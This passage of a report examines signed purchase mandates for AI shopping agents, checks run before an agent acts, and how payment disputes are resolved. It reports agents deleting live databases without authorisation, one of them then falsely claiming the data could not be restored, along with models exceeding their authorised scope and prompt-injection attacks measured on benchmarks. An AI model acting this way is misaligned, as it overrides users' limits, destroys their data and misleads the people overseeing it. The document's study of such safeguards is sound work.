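| Action, autonomous mode only | The agent | The final payment, for the network, and the final cart, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer identifies the key that must sign the next one, so anyone checking a purchase can trace it from the agent to the user and then to the credential provider. Immediate mode has no action layer because the agent only forwards what the user has approved. Mastercard's example is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". In autonomous mode the user might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the agent would choose which ones to buy.

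Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent let the agent hide parts of a mandate. The signature covers a hash of each hideable field combined with a random value, and the random value stops anyone from guessing the contents from the hash. The agent reveals only the fields a recipient needs, and the recipient checks that they match the signed hashes. An airline, for example, does not have to learn which of its rivals the traveller would have accepted. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, points out that no single participant sees the full record.

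Mastercard distinguishes between limits that software enforces, such as the amount, payee and merchant, and descriptive fields that only provide context, such as product name, brand, colour and size. Yet Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), gives buying an item "in the right size" as a typical task for an agent. Software can enforce the size only indirectly, for example if the shop gives each size its own product code and the mandate lists the right code.

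The specification also addresses only part of the problem Mastercard describes, which is that nobody in a transaction can verify that an agent's actions reflect the user's wishes. It provides evidence that the actions were "within the scope delegated by a human user".

Other matters explicitly out of scope include how credential providers enrol users, how companies manage keys, how disputes are resolved and whether a payment complies with regulations. A valid chain of signatures therefore does not prove that the provider enrolled the right person, that the payment met the rules on strong customer authentication, or that the user should lose a dispute.

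### The Lisbon request as a mandate

Suppose the traveller gives the agent the Lisbon request, then goes to bed. AP2 defines limits on the items, merchants, payees, amount, total budget, means of payment, frequency of purchases and payment date. None of them covers a destination or a travel date. The agent has to express those through the list of acceptable items, so it searches for flights and finds 14 itineraries that reach Lisbon on Friday 11 December. The open mandates might then contain the following:

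| What the traveller asked for | What the mandates contain | Does the $385 ticket pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A flight to Lisbon on Friday | One item from a list of 14 itinerary codes | Yes, because its code is on the list |
| A price under $400 | A maximum of 39,999 US cents | Yes |
| Nothing about airlines | Four airlines that the agent chose | Yes |
| Nothing about payment | The traveller's usual card | Yes |
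| Nothing about timing | Expiry at noon the next day | Yes, if the agent buys before then |
| Nothing about connections | Nothing | No check applies |

Each code comes with a free-text title, such as "Lisbon, Fri 11 Dec, 1 stop". Under AP2's check, the merchant's software compares codes and ignores titles, so it cannot check a flight against "Lisbon" or "Friday". A hijacked agent could put the code of a flight to London beside a title that mentions Lisbon. The traveller would approve the flight based on its title, and the airline's software would not detect the mismatch because it checks only the code.

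The bad ticket passes because it was among the 14 that the agent listed and the traveller approved. The screen may have shown the one-hour connection, but few people inspect 14 itineraries at bedtime. The agent made the mistake while compiling the list, before anything was signed, so the signed list contains it.

Even the price limit can be misread. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If the agent entered 39,999 cents and the wallet's software read the number as dollars, the traveller would have approved a limit of nearly $40,000. The signature would still be valid, because it proves only that nobody changed the number, not that both sides read it the same way.

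### One more constraint

AP2 lets developers add new limits. They have to specify a unique name, the fields it uses and a method for checking it. A travel company could define a minimum connection time and set it to 120 minutes for this trip. For every change of planes, the airline's software would then check that

*next departure − previous arrival ≥ 120 minutes*

The $385 ticket leaves only 60 minutes, so it fails. An airline whose software does not recognise the new limit must also reject the order, or ask the traveller to approve a specific itinerary. This is safe, but a new limit will block many good purchases until merchants support it.

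Now suppose the agent finds a $370 ticket that lands at London Heathrow and continues from London Gatwick 130 minutes later. The connection meets the new 120-minute minimum, but the traveller has to collect the bags, travel between the airports and check in again, and will almost certainly miss the second flight. A rule against changing airports would exclude this ticket, but the next one might pass through a country where the traveller needs a visa. The 120-minute minimum would also exclude a comfortable 90-minute connection where the airline transfers the bags.

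A draft submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, points out that Verifiable Intent's limits describe the transaction but not the conditions in which it happens. It proposes limits based on those conditions, such as whether a venue is open or an account has money in it. Such a limit might stop the agent from buying a ticket to an airport closed by a strike.

More limits will catch more bad purchases, and common limits, such as those on connection times, are worth standardising. But someone has to foresee a problem to write a limit for it, and nobody can foresee every problem, for the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. Each added limit also lengthens the list that the user approves without reading.

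### Budgets, cancellations and shared standards

A signed document is fixed at signing, but whether a purchase is within its limits may depend on what has happened since, as with a monthly grocery budget. AP2 has fields for a budget and for how often the agent may buy, but the checking software can apply them only if it has a record of earlier purchases under the same mandate. If the agent spreads its orders over several wallets, each may have only part of that record.

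Cancellation is a similar problem. In an example from Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026), a customer tells an agent to keep ordering dog food. If the dog dies, the mandate's signature is still valid. AP2's designers recommend short expiry times and suggest that agents let users manage their active mandates, but a merchant cannot tell from a mandate whether the customer has changed their mind.

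EMVCo's draft framework of 1 September 2026 addresses this gap. Six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, own EMVCo, so its specifications tend to be widely adopted. The draft proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where authorised companies could register a consumer's instructions, look them up and keep their status current before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo says this would complement the cryptographic assurance that Verifiable Intent provides. If the traveller cancels the instruction at nine and the agent's provider records the cancellation, a merchant could find out before accepting an order at ten.

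A shared service that stores what people have asked their agents to buy reduces their privacy somewhat, because it could accumulate the information that hidden fields are supposed to protect. How much privacy they lose will depend largely on which companies may retrieve the data and how much of it they can see.

The framework is at an early stage and is not yet binding. The consultation closed on 30 September, and two days later PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) described the framework as still in development. The same article reports that 56% of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

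Other efforts aim to keep the schemes from diverging. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, whose working groups on agent authentication and payments will continue to standardise it. On 10 September, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International announced a joint framework for identifying and verifying shopping agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Electronic Payments International reports that the three companies will also look for ways to align Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Verifiable Intent and Ant's own protocol around common principles. Each company would still decide for itself which agents and payments to accept.

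### What the records offer in a dispute

Under AP2, whoever reviews a dispute verifies both mandates, recomputes the hash of the signed cart and confirms that each receipt matches its mandate. If these checks pass, the reviewer can use the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". A card network might, for example, compare the items in the checkout mandate with the customer's complaint.

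AP2 leaves the rest to others, including how long companies must keep the records and how a reviewer obtains them. This could be a practical problem because different companies hold different parts of the record. If the traveller complains to the card issuer, the payment mandate shows $385 and the name of the airline, but the itinerary is in the checkout mandate, which the airline and the agent hold. AP2's designers think an automated way to retrieve it would be very useful, but version 0.2 doesn't include one.

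The other designs are less specific. Under version 0.1 of AP2, merchants would submit mandates when they contest a chargeback, which is the reversal of a card payment after a dispute. Mastercard's specification excludes dispute resolution, although Fourez expects all parties to rely on its "clear audit trail". EMVCo wants its Intent Services to support what happens after a purchase as well. PYMNTS suggests that future disputes may need a record of what the consumer told the agent, how long the permission lasted and whether the purchase stayed within it. None of these designs determines how much weight a mandate should carry, which is for card networks, regulators and courts to decide.

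The record helps different parties depending on what went wrong. If the agent had paid $450, the mandate would be strong evidence for the traveller. For the $385 ticket, it mostly helps the airline and the agent's provider, who can use it to show that the purchase met every limit the traveller approved.

### Is the intent really verified?

Mastercard calls its scheme "Verifiable Intent", and Google lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among AP2's guiding principles. Both schemes verify that someone approved certain limits and that a purchase fell within them. Critics can fairly object that this does not verify intent, because the limits may not capture what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman argue that no system can check whether they do.

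The schemes still rely on inference, because the agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate before the user sees it. AP2's specification does not define how the agent does this. The user then signs the agent's interpretation, which will usually match what the user wants when the purchase is a single item with a clear price. A signature on a list of 14 flights shows much less about what the user had in mind.

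Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, make a related point about organisations, noting that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose. They work for ChainIT, which sells an alternative, so they have an interest in finding existing schemes inadequate. Their system records the purpose of a delegation and checks whether the delegation is still in force. But it also tests payments against conditions written in advance, so it would probably approve the Lisbon ticket unless one of those conditions concerned connections.

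The designers' best reply is that a record fixed in advance limits later disagreement, even if it is incomplete. When something goes wrong, Fourez writes, "everyone needs facts — not guesswork." After a ruined trip, the traveller may sincerely remember asking for a direct flight, and the provider may insist that the traveller didn't care about the price. A mandate prevents both of them from changing their story about the limits, and the signed cart prevents the airline from changing its description of the ticket. The only real disagreement left is whether the agent should have avoided a one-hour connection.

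AP2's designers also acknowledge that an agent may still choose badly, but they claim that the limits cap the damage. If the companies involved apply the limits correctly, a traveller who approves a $399.99 maximum for one purchase should not lose $4,000, whatever the agent does.

This defence of the records is convincing, but it does not justify their name. "Verifiable limits" would describe both schemes more accurately. The name matters because a reviewer who sees a document labelled as the user's verified intent may assume that it is complete, and so treat five satisfied limits and no violations as approval of the ticket. The reviewer would then be applying the literal standard instead of the reasonable-agent standard that agency law uses.

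Storing the traveller's original request and the agent's restatement with the mandate would reduce this risk. Software could not reliably check either, but a person deciding a dispute could read both in a minute. Users would give up some privacy, though the companies could keep the text hidden unless someone disputed the purchase.

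## Checking an action against intent before it happens

Many AI agents work without anything like a mandate. A coding agent, for example, may have only a developer's access token and a sentence or two of instructions. It can destroy a company's data without spending any money, and a card network can't reverse that loss as it can a payment.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but he tried and recovered the data.

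Lemkin obviously didn't want his database deleted, and the freeze was a clear limit, but evidently no software outside the model enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

A similar deletion happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent Running Claude* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The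 volume held the live database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said one request wiped out the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the Railway account. Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the volume immediately, as it would have for any script. A person deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway later recovered all the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to requests from software too.

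The token made the deletion possible, but that doesn't mean PocketOS had authorised it. In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish between the tools an agent can use and what it may do with them. PocketOS's agent had the task of fixing a test environment, and no one had asked it to touch the live system.

In both cases the damage looked permanent at first but wasn't. Replit's agent wrongly said that the data couldn't be restored, and PocketOS's backups still existed after they disappeared from Railway's screens. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that it can undo something permanent. The company that runs the database is a better source on what can be undone than the model's guess.

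### How often agents exceed their task

AI developers have begun to measure how often agents go beyond their task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. The model can either exceed its scope or stop and ask for help, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

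A model with a result of zero could still fail in later use. If it passes 100 runs without a failure, for example, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. OpenAI also designed this test around an incident it already knew about. For a broader comparison in its safety report on Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. That is a much smaller improvement than a drop to zero, although the two results are not directly comparable because these flags cover more than exceeding a task. OpenAI adds that models can sometimes tell when they are in a test, which limits how far either result applies to ordinary use.

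Anthropic describes similar behaviour in the June 2026 safety report on its model Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. When Anthropic examined the model's internal workings, it found signs that the model knew at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, clearer instructions would not have prevented them, because the model had not misunderstood anything.

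In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found that Claude repeatedly tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet, and that it was repeatedly willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents too.

A model can also accept claims of authorisation too readily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of its models. An attacker might exploit this by planting a note that says the owner has already approved a deletion, so it makes sense to put at least some of the checks outside the model.

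### Rule checks and intent checks

Before an agent acts, a system can run a rule check, an intent check or both. A rule check compares the action with fixed limits and gives a yes-or-no answer. It can establish that $385 is under a $400 limit, or that a storage volume is not on the list of volumes the agent may delete. An intent check estimates how likely the action is to serve the request. Its result is a probability or a score, which the system may then turn into a decision to proceed or stop.

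Either a rule or an intent check could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A rule could have blocked all deletions in the live system while the agent was working on the test environment. An intent check could have stopped the deletion because someone who wants a login problem fixed probably does not want a storage volume deleted. The rule would have been more reliable, but only if someone had written it beforehand and software outside the model had enforced it.

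An intent check should be able to block an action that the rules allow, but not to permit one that they forbid. If a high enough score on the check could override a rule, an attacker would only have to make a forbidden action look helpful. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish relevance to a task from a grant of authority.

### A purpose declared in advance

In the *Bounded Agents* scheme, a purpose declared at the start of a session can only narrow what the agent may do. The scheme's term for this is "intent binding", but it is a rule check. Software compares the type and target of each action with the declared lists, without estimating anything.

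Purpose is one of six conditions that every action must meet. The others concern the agent's identity, its scope, the current task, approval for high-impact actions, and whether the system can record the action. The scope condition also depends on what the agent did earlier in the session. For example, an agent might have permission to read confidential files and to send external email, but the system can forbid it from doing both in one session because it could then leak the files.

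The main test assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model. It used 609 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so the results depend on the checks and not on how well the model resists manipulation.

| Type of attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
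|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendars or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rule on combinations accounts for most of the improvement in the first row, and the declared purpose accounts for most of it in the other two. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Four deleted files using a combination that nobody had thought to forbid. In the other 14, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task. If the task involves writing to a calendar, for instance, the check cannot distinguish the event the user wants from one the attacker adds.

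The bad Lisbon ticket would get through for the same reason. Another benchmark, InjecAgent, includes 510 attacks that do direct harm. The scheme let 60.4% of them through, mostly because a single permitted type of action was enough to cause the harm. It leaves checking details, such as the amount of a payment, to other tools.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 combinations, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave those approvals. Asking for approval therefore recovered more than a third of the lost work. Asking real people would recover less, because they are sometimes unavailable and sometimes approve the wrong action.

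One researcher designed the scheme, wrote the restrictions for each benchmark and ran the tests, and none of the data comes from real use. The results are good evidence that software can enforce a well-written list, but weaker evidence about whether ordinary users would write good lists.

### Estimating intent from a description

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system that tries to estimate intent in government work where one AI agent passes parts of a job to another. Before each handover, a service outside the agents checks seven properties. Six are fixed rules, for example that no agent can pass on more authority than it received. The seventh is whether the subtask still serves the original request, which Patil treats as a matter of probability.

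The intent check has three steps:

1. A filter rejects descriptions that contain suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model compares the subtask with the original goal and judges whether the two contradict each other.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, but the description contains ordinary work words such as "verify" or "calculate" and nothing suspicious, the system overrides the model and lets the subtask through.

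The last step reduces false alarms, but it also gives an attacker an easy disguise.

Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, including 150 attacks. The intent check alone caught 20 of the attacks (13.3%) when it used an off-the-shelf language model. Patil then trained the model on 190 examples of government work, holding some back each time for testing, and its detection of malicious requests rose from 1.7% to 88.3%. The paper also lists 88.3% for the 150 attacks, but no whole number out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure probably applies only to the 190 examples. In a separate test with carefully reworded attacks, the intent check caught only 13%.

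Some requests are ambiguous however well the check works. Patil wrote eight descriptions that each fit both an innocent and a harmful purpose. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean supporting veterans or selling their data to insurers. Patil uses these examples to argue that no check with fixed yes-or-no answers can be right every time. A probabilistic check has the same problem, because it must give identical words the same score. More information would help, such as who the partners are and what they will receive.

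SentinelAgent as a whole stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 legitimate scenarios. Its limits on which operations an agent may call and what kinds of output it may return would have achieved this without the intent check. This does not show that intent checks are unnecessary, because Patil built each attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it, and acknowledges this as a weakness of the test. An attack with an innocent description, a permitted operation and a permitted kind of output would have passed, and most permitted but unintended actions have all three features.

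A check for contradictions between the request and the action would not flag the Lisbon ticket, because "Book a one-stop flight to Lisbon on Friday for $385" does not contradict "Book a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $400". A larger language model that also saw the itinerary would be more likely to notice the one-hour connection. But if the same model had chosen the ticket, it might overlook the connection again.

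### When the agent should ask

An estimate of intent is useful if it helps the agent decide whether to ask first. The rough test for unclear instructions, which compares the expected loss from acting with the cost of asking, works here too. Let *p* now be the probability that the principal intends the action (not, as before, that they would object), *L* the loss that nobody can recover if the principal does not, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should act without asking when

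(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose that interrupting the traveller costs $2 worth of time and attention.

| Action | Unrecoverable loss if unintended | The agent can act without asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a non-refundable ticket | $385 | 0.995 |
| Buying a ticket with a $20 cancellation fee | $20 | 0.90 |
| Deleting data that would cost $100,000 to recreate | $100,000 | 0.99998 |

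An agent that is 95% sure should therefore buy the ticket with the $20 fee but ask before buying the non-refundable one. For the deletion, the threshold is so high that no realistic estimate could be trusted to meet it, so a fixed rule that such deletions always need approval is simpler and safer.

The cost of asking includes the cost of waiting for an answer. If the traveller is asleep and the fare has an even chance of rising by $40 before morning, asking costs about $22 instead of $2. The threshold for the $385 ticket then falls to about 0.94.

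The formula assumes that asking reveals what the principal wants, but in practice people approve things without reading them. If the traveller would notice a bad ticket only half the time, asking prevents only half the expected loss. At *p* = 0.95, acting without asking has an expected loss of about $19. Asking reduces the total cost to $2 if the traveller is attentive, but only to about $12 if not. Asking is still worthwhile here, but a better question would help a lot. "You'd have one hour to clear customs and recheck your bags. Book it anyway?" is much more likely to expose the problem than "Book this flight for $385?"

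Reducing *L* is often better than asking. Railway's 48-hour delay makes most unintended deletions harmless if someone notices in time, so agents can delete things without constantly interrupting people. An agent can also look for a refundable fare, or hold a seat without paying.

Bhatia and Neuman warn that if mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let agents guess more often. The formula also permits more guessing when *L* is smaller, because the threshold is lower. This is reasonable if *L* includes everything the principal loses. But suppose that cancelling the ticket with the $20 fee also takes $25 worth of the traveller's time. The right threshold is then 0.96, but a developer who counts only the fee will set it at 0.90. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that every reversed action should count against the agent's reputation, even if the reversal worked perfectly. They acknowledge that nobody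 has yet measured whether easy recovery makes developers careless.

*Bounded Agents* scores each action with a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. Actions that score above a threshold need a person's approval. Each approval works only once, for one exact action, so an agent cannot use approval for deleting a test volume to delete a live one, and a planted note claiming approval has no effect.

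This method does not need an estimate of intent, which makes it much easier to apply. But it makes the agent ask about an expensive action even when the principal obviously wants it. Adding the scores can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the three parts have equal weight and the threshold is 0.5. A non-refundable ticket might score 1 for irreversibility, 0.1 for reach and 0.2 for sensitivity. The average is 0.43, so the agent would buy it without asking. Bhatia and Neuman think reversibility should be the main factor because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. That seems right for purchases and deletions.

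### Can anyone check the estimate?

A threshold of 0.995 is meaningful only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that principals intend about 99.5% of the actions the system rates at 0.995. Bhatia and Neuman argue that because a system can never observe what a user wanted, there is no ground truth for setting the threshold, and complaints and corrections are a poor substitute. They call this the calibration paradox.

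User complaints are noisy evidence of how many of an agent's purchases were unintended. Suppose users complain about 5% of all purchases. If they complain about 60% of unintended purchases and 2% of intended ones, about 5% of the purchases were unintended. If they complain about only 30% of unintended purchases and still 2% of intended ones, the figure is about 11%. The complaint rate alone is not enough to determine which figure is correct.

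Noisy evidence is still useful, and some of it is much better than the rest. A traveller who cancels a minute after booking cannot be reacting to how the trip went. Silence is harder to interpret, because the traveller may have been satisfied, busy or lucky. Lemkin's reaction to losing his database made it clear that he had not wanted it deleted. Clear cases like his can at least show that a system is badly wrong, for example if it had rated that deletion at 0.99.

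Providers can also collect better evidence by asking users about a random sample of the actions an agent would otherwise take without asking. Suppose an agent is about to make some purchases on its own because it estimates a 0.995 probability that the user would approve each one. The provider could ask users about a random sample of these purchases anyway. The users would answer before they knew how the purchases turned out, so the outcome couldn't influence their answers. If 2% of them said no, rather than the expected 0.5%, the provider would know that the estimates were too high.

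A provider would need roughly 2,000 answers to distinguish reliably between a true rate of 99.5% and one of 99%. At $2 each, that is $4,000 worth of users' attention, which is not much when spread over many users. Some users would approve without reading, so the provider would also need to know how often they miss mistakes. It could measure this by occasionally showing users a purchase they had clearly not requested, and then cancelling it.

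This method works for common actions such as buying flights, but few agents delete live databases often enough to provide 2,000 examples. Calibration on ordinary requests also would not hold up against attackers, who can choose their words to get a high score. SentinelAgent's intent check did far worse on reworded attacks than on examples that resembled its training data.

Sometimes the user also has no earlier intention to discover. A traveller may never have thought about whether a 90-minute connection is acceptable until the agent asks, and then forms a preference by answering. That answer is still a good reason to buy the ticket or not, but it does not show whether the agent's estimate was right.

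Bhatia and Neuman are right that no one can verify intent with certainty, but they understate how much can be learned about it. Providers can test their estimates of intent well enough to set a sensible threshold for frequent, low-value actions. They mostly cannot do this for rare and irreversible actions, so they should require approval for those whatever the estimate is.

### Two results instead of one

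Bhatia and Neuman also recommend that systems report the rule check and the intent estimate separately. Their reasoning does not depend on the calibration paradox. The Lisbon trip shows why the advice is good, though the estimates in this example are invented.

| Proposed purchase | Rule check | Estimated chance that the traveller wants it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $385, non-refundable, with the one-hour connection | Pass | 0.10 | Look for another flight, or ask |
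| $385, non-refundable, direct | Pass | 0.97 | Ask |
| $385, direct, with a $20 cancellation fee | Pass | 0.97 | Buy it |
| $410, direct | Fail | 0.95 | Describe it and ask the traveller to raise the limit |

A single combined score might rank the $410 flight above the first ticket. That would be a fair guess about the traveller's preferences, but it would hide the broken limit. The first ticket passes every rule, so a single "verified" label would hide the doubt about whether the traveller wanted it. With separate results for limits and intent, a person reviewing the purchase later could see that the agent had stayed within its limits but had good reason to doubt that the traveller wanted the ticket.

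The agent should ask about a direct flight even when it is 97% sure the traveller wants it, because a 3% chance of losing $385 is an expected loss of about $12, and the question costs $2. Some travellers might still find the question odd. If such questions annoy a traveller, *c* is higher than $2, and the provider should let the traveller adjust it.

The two results also differ in how easily another company can check them. If the traveller's agent sends an airline's agent a spending limit and an intent score of 0.97, the airline can compare its price with the limit, but it cannot recalculate the score without the conversation behind it. Sending that conversation would reveal a good deal about the traveller. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare score is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it, because the recipient may stop checking for problems itself. An airline that sees a suitcase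 and a one-hour connection on the same booking should ask about it even if the score is 0.97.

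## How disputes are decided and losses allocated

The traveller wakes up, opens the confirmation for the $385 ticket and notices the one-hour connection. The airline refuses a refund, so the traveller contacts the bank that issued the card. What happens next depends on the type of card and the country. A US bank has to run an error investigation if the traveller paid by debit card. The bank may also try a chargeback, which reverses the payment through the card network. In the UK, a customer who disagrees with the bank can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. All three procedures predate AI agents, and they could produce different results for the same ticket.

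### A US bank's error investigation

Regulation E requires a bank to investigate once a customer reports an error, orally or in writing. Errors include unauthorised and incorrect transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains that the bank must report its findings within three business days of finishing the investigation, and correct an error within one business day of finding it. The bank cannot wait for more information from the customer before investigating, or insist that the customer contact the merchant first.

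The investigation must also be reasonable. The Bureau found that one institution broke this rule by summarily rejecting disputes from customers who had bought from the same merchant before. Banks may be tempted to do the same with purchases by AI agents, because agents often return to the same shops. But even if the traveller wanted five earlier flights, that does not show that the traveller authorised a sixth.

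If the dispute reaches court, under section 1693g(b) of title 15 of the US Code the bank must prove either that the transfer was authorised or that the customer is liable for an unauthorised one. Benton gives an example in which a thief steals a debit card on Monday and the customer notices the same day. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the customer tells the bank on Friday. The bank can hold the customer liable for $500, but only because it can show that a report by Wednesday would have prevented the $600 payment.

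The burden of proof does not help the Lisbon traveller much, because nobody disputes who sent the payment. If the traveller typed the card number into the agent's app, the bank can probably prove that and rely on the furnished-device rule, which covers delegates who exceed their instructions. The burden matters more if an attacker may have controlled the agent, or if nobody is sure how the agent got access.

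The bank must review the relevant information in its own records, but those records don't include the traveller's request. It can therefore investigate properly without learning what the traveller asked for.

### A chargeback

Regulation E determines what the bank owes its customer. The card network's rules determine whether the bank can recover the money from the merchant, and they cannot reduce the customer's rights under the regulation.

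To start a chargeback on a Visa card, the cardholder's bank files a dispute under one of Visa's numbered conditions. The merchant's bank passes it to the merchant, who either accepts the loss or sends evidence. Each step has a deadline. None of the conditions listed by Visa (2024) is specifically for an agent that stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing. In November 2026 Chargeflow found that none of the main card networks' agent programmes had added a separate dispute process, so the cardholder's bank has to use the closest existing condition.

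| The traveller's complaint | Closest Visa condition | The airline's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't make this purchase" | 10.4, fraud without the card present | The traveller's own agent made it |
| "Nobody could make this connection" | 13.3, not as described | The itinerary showed the connection time |
| "I cancelled the ticket" | 13.7, cancelled services | The checkout page disclosed that the fare was non-refundable |
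| "The agent booked me twice" | 12.6, duplicate processing | There were two bookings, and the airline charged once for each |

Visa treats a refund policy as disclosed if the website shows it near the final "submit" button, or earlier with a box to tick. When an agent ticks the box, the airline has met this requirement even if no person has seen the policy.

Human buyers lose this kind of dispute too. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman describes a case in which Mrs N noticed after making a booking that it had cost more than she expected. She cancelled it and suspected fraud, but HSBC told her to raise a dispute instead. The bank refunded her in November 2024, but in January 2025 it rejected the dispute because the booking was non-refundable, and said it would take the money back.

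Calling the purchase fraud would not help the traveller either. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) describes how a merchant can defeat a fraud claim with two earlier purchases on the same card, made 120 to 365 days before the dispute and not reported as fraud. At least two of four details must match across the purchases: the customer's login, the delivery address, the device and the IP address. One of the matching details must be the device or the IP address. If the evidence qualifies, the issuer bears the loss. Visa updated these rules for disputes processed from 24 October 2026.

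The test is whether the cardholder, or someone they authorised, took part in the purchase. An agent that bought two good tickets in spring would probably leave the same login and internet address when it bought the bad one in December. That match is fair evidence against a false claim of fraud, but it is irrelevant to a complaint about the ticket's connection. It may also be weaker evidence than it would be for a person buying at home, because thousands of users' agents could share one internet address.

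### A complaint to the ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms. It is free, but customers must normally complain to the firm first, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. The service's published decision *DRN-6200669* explains that the ombudsman must decide what is fair and reasonable, taking into account the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. When the facts are unclear, the ombudsman decides what most likely happened, and can weigh the customer's testimony against the bank's technical evidence.

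The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5871662* concerns a payment that passed the authentication test but failed the consent test. Mr D entered his card details to book a hotel online and ticked a box agreeing to make the booking. When his bank, Monzo, asked him to approve the payment, he clicked "Decline" because the total was higher than the price he had first seen. He probably also told Monzo that he had changed his mind. Someone on the merchant's side then submitted his card details again, and the payment went through without an approval screen.

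Monzo tried a chargeback, but the merchant defended it with evidence that Mr D had agreed to pay. The ombudsman nevertheless upheld his complaint, after considering three questions:

- Was the payment authenticated? Yes, because the merchant had used his genuine card number, security code, expiry date and address.
- Did he consent to the second payment? No, because he had withdrawn his consent by declining the first one and had not completed any steps to approve another.
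- Had he let the merchant keep his card details and charge them later? There was no clear evidence of this, partly because the website seemed designed to hide important information.

The ombudsman accepted that Monzo had not necessarily done anything wrong and that Mr D still owed the money under his contract. But Monzo had to refund him, with 8% interest, because he had not consented to the payment. The merchant had won the chargeback, so Monzo bore the loss.

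The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6053075* reached the same result under separate headings for authentication and consent. Mrs R found accommodation for £750, but her card app asked her to approve £1,377, so she declined. The merchant charged her stored card anyway. The issuer, NewDay, argued that it could not have known the two requests were related, but the ombudsman required NewDay to remove the charge.

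A bank can also fail at the earlier stage of proving that a payment was authenticated, which it must do before consent becomes relevant. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5600644*, the ombudsman had explained in a provisional decision that Santander had provided no evidence that the disputed payments were authenticated.

An AI agent could easily recreate Mr D's case. If the traveller declines the $385 payment in the issuer's app and the agent tries again with stored card details, the traveller would have a strong complaint. Without that refusal, the complaint would be weaker. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6295824* notes that someone acting for the customer can give consent by completing the agreed steps, so an ombudsman would have to decide whether the issuer's terms allowed the agent to do so. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators may split authorisation into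 stages, starting with the user's permission to act within set limits.

### What each side has to prove

Evidence that answers one question often does little to answer the others.

| Question | What someone must show | Who usually has to show it | Usual evidence | How the proof can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The credential was genuine, and its holder or an enrolled agent presented it | The bank or card issuer | Device logs, approval codes, signatures | The bank has no log, or a thief passed the checks |
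| Consent | The customer agreed to this payment, or to a series that includes it, in the agreed form | The UK payment provider | The screen the customer saw, the approval, the terms in force | The customer declined, or approved a different amount |
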